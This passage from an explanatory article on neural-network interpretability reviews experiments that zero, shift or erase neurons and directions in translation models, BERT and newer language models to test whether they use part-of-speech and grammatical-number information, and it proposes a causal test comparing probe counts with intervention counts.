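The elastic net would spread its weight over both neurons, so both could count towards the label, but the model doesn't use neuron 2. The probe is trained to predict the annotators' labels and the model is trained to predict words, so they may not use the same neurons. To find out which neurons the model uses, researchers have to change chosen neurons while it runs and check whether the output changes.

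### Removing neurons from a translation model

Dalvi and colleagues set neurons in their English–French translation model to zero, a few at a time, in several orders. They scored the translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

One ranking of the neurons came from the part-of-speech probe and another from the semantic probe. For a third, which used no labels, Dalvi and colleagues trained three models on different parts of the data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in the other two models. They reasoned that separately trained models would all learn whatever matters most for translation.

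Zeroing the 50 neurons with the highest correlations, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the 50 with the lowest correlations lowered it by only 0.5. Zeroing neurons in the part-of-speech order did less damage than starting from the highest correlations, but more than starting from the lowest. The semantic order did slightly more damage than the part-of-speech order.

The neurons that matter most for parts of speech are therefore not the ones that matter most for translation, which is unsurprising because translation depends on more than parts of speech. For example, several of the neurons with high correlations track a word's position in the sentence. BLEU also can't show whether the damaged model confused nouns with verbs or translated worse in general. The comparison didn't include a random order, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the part-of-speech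 neurons.

### Turning "sleeps" into "slept"

Antverg and Belinkov checked what kind of mistake an intervention causes. They took multilingual BERT and changed the top k neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12 for every word that has a given attribute, such as tense. The remaining layers then ran as usual and predicted the words. Antverg and Belinkov measured two things:

- the error rate, which is the share of words that the model got wrong;
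- the share of words where the model kept the lemma (the dictionary form) but changed the attribute.

If the attribute is tense, changing "sleeps" to "slept" counts towards both measures, but changing "makes" to "prepared" counts only as an error because the lemma is different.

The first intervention set the chosen neurons to zero. In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not affect the output. Beyond that, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and eventually meaningless punctuation. The intervention rarely changed only the attribute. In some settings, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

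The second intervention shifted the neurons towards another value of the attribute. To change a word from value z to value z′, each chosen neuron h_j becomes

h_j + α_j × (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

As in the mean-difference ranking, q_j(z) is the neuron's average for value z. The factor α_j is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest.

Shifting neurons worked much better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons of the mean-difference ranking changed the gender but kept the lemma for 37% of words, with an error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons did this for 0% of words, with an error rate of 1%.

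Antverg and Belinkov then raised the number of neurons until the share of such changes stopped growing. The table shows how many neurons this took in layer 2, with the share of changed words in brackets.

| Attribute | Mean-difference ranking | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 30 (38%) | 60 (39%) | 150 (26%) |
| English number | 90 (6%) | 70 (4%) | 60 (2%) |
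| Spanish gender | 50 (37%) | 50 (29%) | 80 (25%) |
| Spanish number | 60 (35%) | 110 (28%) | 100 (19%) |
| French number | 60 (25%) | 110 (19%) | 150 (9%) |

The Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets for probing, but here it has the lowest share in every row. A classifier can easily predict labels from its neurons, yet changing them affects the model less than changing those the other rankings select. The two figures in each cell need to be read together. For example, the Gaussian ranking needed the fewest neurons for English number only because its effect stopped growing at 2%.

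The mean-difference ranking has an advantage in this test. Each shift is proportional to the difference between two averages, and this ranking puts the neurons with the largest differences first. When an attribute has two values, no other choice of k neurons would shift the activations further in total. The ranking's top neurons may therefore change the output more partly because the intervention shifts them further. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift.

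But the size of the shift can't explain all the results. In XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa, the linear ranking did about as well overall as the mean-difference ranking. For English tense in layer 7, the linear ranking changed 34% of words with 50 neurons, while the mean-difference ranking changed 9% with 60.

The number of neurons needed also depends heavily on the model. In a French-only model, ten neurons in layer 2 were enough to change the grammatical number of about half the words, regardless of which ranking was used to select them. In multilingual BERT, it took 60 to 150 neurons to change far fewer words.

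### Why zeroing can miss neurons that matter

The model may use a neuron even if zeroing it has no effect, for example, because other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose ten neurons are each 1 for plural words and −1 for singular words, and the next layer treats a word as plural if their sum is above zero. Zeroing nine neurons still leaves a sum of 1 for a plural word, so the output stays plural. Someone who zeroed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

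Shifting, by contrast, can change the output through a single neuron. The averages for singular and plural differ by 2, so a factor of 8 moves the first neuron from 1 to −15. The sum falls from 10 to −6, and the output becomes singular. This works only because the shift gives the neuron a value that it never has in normal use. The model uses all ten neurons, but zeroing suggests that it uses none and shifting suggests that it uses one.

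The effect of zeroing a neuron also depends on its usual values. If a neuron averages 0.1 on plural words and −0.1 on singular words, zeroing hardly changes it. If it averages 5 on plural words and 4 on singular words, zeroing moves it far outside its usual range, and any errors may come from that rather than from lost information about grammatical number. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over all words avoids this problem.

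*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed neurons for syntax and found that models could use later layers to recover from damage to early ones. This could be why Antverg and Belinkov could zero more neurons in layer 2 than in layers 7 and 12. They also left every word visible to the model, so it could often get the right answer by copying the word instead of using its grammar.

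### Removing information instead of neurons

An older method removes a property from the whole vector. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer and erased the directions that it used. If w is one of these directions, with length 1, the vector h becomes

h − (w · h) w

The probe then gets no information from that direction. They trained a new probe on what remained, erased its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

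Elazar and colleagues' results show that a model can hold information without using it. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Yet erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words it could see, and its accuracy at guessing hidden words fell by less than a point. Elazar and colleagues point out that earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's performance fell when the property was erased, though six is a very small sample.

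Parts of speech did affect how well BERT guessed hidden words. The table shows its accuracy before and after Elazar and colleagues erased the distinctions between 12 part-of-speech labels.

| Label of the hidden word | Before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 78.0% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| Particles | 96.4% | 18.7% | 95.7% |
| Determiners | 82.3% | 16.6% | 83.5% |
| Pronouns | 70.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
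| Verbs | 46.7% | 35.0% | 44.9% |
| Nouns | 42.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% |

Accuracy fell most on function words, which have low neuron counts, and least on nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". The pattern was similar when Elazar and colleagues erased only the difference between one label and the others. Overall accuracy fell by 5.9 points when they erased the determiner label but by only 1.2 for the noun label, barely more than when they erased random directions.

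The first experiment removed 240 directions, each of which can involve all 768 neurons, so it doesn't show that BERT stores function words in a few important neurons. The size of the effect also has a simpler explanation. If the hidden word is known to be a determiner, only a few words are possible, and "the" is a good guess. Knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, so removing that information has a smaller effect.

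Removing so many directions can also destroy unrelated information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with 45 finer part-of-speech labels. They needed 765 projections, although each vector has only 768 numbers. BERT's accuracy on visible words fell from 94.1% to 14.6%, but 765 random projections reduced it even further, to 4.9%. The original method therefore couldn't show that losing part-of-speech information caused the drop.

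They also tried a gentler method, which uses one direction per label. Each direction is the average vector of the label's words minus the average vector of all other words. Removing these 45 directions reduced accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about a property, gave a similar result.

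With 12 labels, both newer methods again affected determiners far more than nouns. Accuracy fell by 68 points for determiners, while for nouns it fell by 5 points with one method and rose slightly with the other. Particles were unaffected, unlike in the original study. But Dobrzeniecka and colleagues appear to have tested very few words of each kind, so this difference between the studies could easily be due to chance. For example, an accuracy of 88.24% for determiners matches 30 correct out of 34.

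### Interventions in newer models

Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled all 5,228 feed-forward neurons (1.1% of the total) that they had selected for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Llama-3-8B. For 200 unfinished sentences per category, they checked whether the next word still belonged to the same category.

| Category of the next word | Changed after disabling selected neurons | Changed after disabling random neurons |
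|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The selected neurons clearly affect the output. But random neurons are a weak control, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected neurons that contribute heavily to the predicted word, and disabling any such neurons might disrupt the prediction. A better control would be neurons that contribute just as much but have no link to the categories, like those the researchers filtered out. The table also doesn't show how many neurons any one category needs, because the researchers disabled the neurons for all four categories at once.

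A much smaller set of neurons can affect a closed class such as pronouns. *GKnow* (2026) disabled the five neurons in an Olmo model that contributed most to predictions about gender, and personal pronouns became less likely. Disabling random neurons had no statistically significant effect. However, the study selected neurons for gender, so a probe for the pronoun label might select different ones.

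*Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) also studies function words. It tests how interventions that turn one German definite article into another affect the different combinations of gender and case. These articles are all determiners, so the interventions don't test how the model distinguishes determiners from other words.

The closest thing to a count based on interventions comes from sparse autoencoder latents for grammatical number. Solinsky and Pakhomov used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They gave a latent in the plural sentence the value that it has in the singular one, then measured how far the model's preference moved towards singular verbs:

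strength = (preference after the swap − plural preference) / (singular preference − plural preference)

For example, if the preference for singular verbs is 2 in the singular sentence and −1 in the plural one, a swap that raises the −1 to 0.5 has a strength of 1.5/3, or 50%. Solinsky and Pakhomov also made the swap in the other direction. The table shows how many latents for the embedding layer had a strength above 20% in at least one direction.

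| Start of the sentence | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dogs in the park", verb for "dogs" | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| "The dogs that the woman sees", verb for "dogs" | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| "The dogs that the woman", verb for "woman" | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The larger models had fewer such latents. In Pythia, the strengths of the eight latents for the second type of sentence add up to 360%, so they must largely duplicate each other. The researchers suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several latents, which would make the counts too high.

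All but one of the latents in the table are more active for plural nouns than singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mark plurals and treat singular as the default. An elastic-net probe with only these two labels couldn't reveal this, because it always selects the same number of neurons for both.

Pythia also has more latents that mark plural nouns than latents that affect the verb. Conversely, one latent strongly promoted plural verbs whenever Solinsky and Pakhomov switched it on at the end of a phrase like "The man that the dog sees". In normal use, it tracked the number of "dog", not of "man", so the model can't have been using it to choose the verb for "man". An intervention can therefore make a unit do something it doesn't normally do. To rule this out, researchers also need to check that the unit's ordinary values differ in the right way between sentences.

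### The missing test

None of these experiments shows whether the model itself uses only a few neurons for a label that a probe can predict from a few neurons. Antverg and Belinkov's interventions cover only tense, number and gender. Amnesic probing covers part-of-speech labels but removes directions rather than neurons. To test whether the model relies on equally few neurons, researchers would need to intervene on the neurons selected for each label and compare the number needed to change the model's behaviour with the number the probe needs.

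A researcher could run it on hidden words in BERT:

1. Train the probe on one layer's vectors for hidden words, and count the neurons for each label.
2. Pair each sentence with another in which the hidden word has a different label. For TO, "They want to leave" could go with "They want the dog".
3. Copy the label's top k neurons from the second sentence into the first, at the position of the hidden word.
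4. Measure how much less likely BERT becomes to predict a word with the original label.

Let P be the total probability of words with the original label before the intervention, P_k the probability after copying k neurons, and P_all the probability after copying the whole vector. The effect is

E(k) = (P − P_k) / (P − P_all)

Suppose "to" has a probability of 0.90 in the first sentence, and copying the whole vector lowers it to 0.10. If copying ten neurons lowers it to 0.26, those neurons produce 0.64/0.80, or 80%, of the full effect. The smallest number of neurons, k, that reaches 80% on average could serve as the label's causal count. Copying from a real sentence also keeps each neuron within its normal range, unlike zeroing it or shifting it by a factor of 8.

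Comparing the two counts would distinguish four cases:

| Probe's count | Causal count | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The label is localised in the model's computation too |
| Low | High | The probe found a few convenient neurons, but the model uses many others |
| High | Low | The model acts on a few neurons, and the rest carry copies or unused information |
| High | High | The label is distributed in the model's computation too |

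The causal count would still depend on the ranking, so the researcher should try several rankings and keep the smallest count. The test also needs random sets of neurons of the same size that change the activations by a similar amount. Further checks could follow *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026), which switches off latents that respond to ungrammatical sentences. It requires that the model's treatment of those sentences changes, its treatment of grammatical ones stays almost the same, and the first effect is larger than the second. For TO, the equivalent would be that "to" becomes less likely where it belongs, while predictions of nouns and determiners elsewhere hardly change.

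Plural names would be harder to test because thousands of words could fill the gap, and many of them can have other labels. The researcher could instead leave the name visible and hide the verb after it. If copying the values of a few neurons from "Carolina" into "Carolinas" made BERT give "is" a higher probability than "are", those neurons would affect how BERT distinguishes singular names (NNP) from plural names (NNPS). Testing how BERT distinguishes names from common nouns would need a different method, since both take the same verbs.
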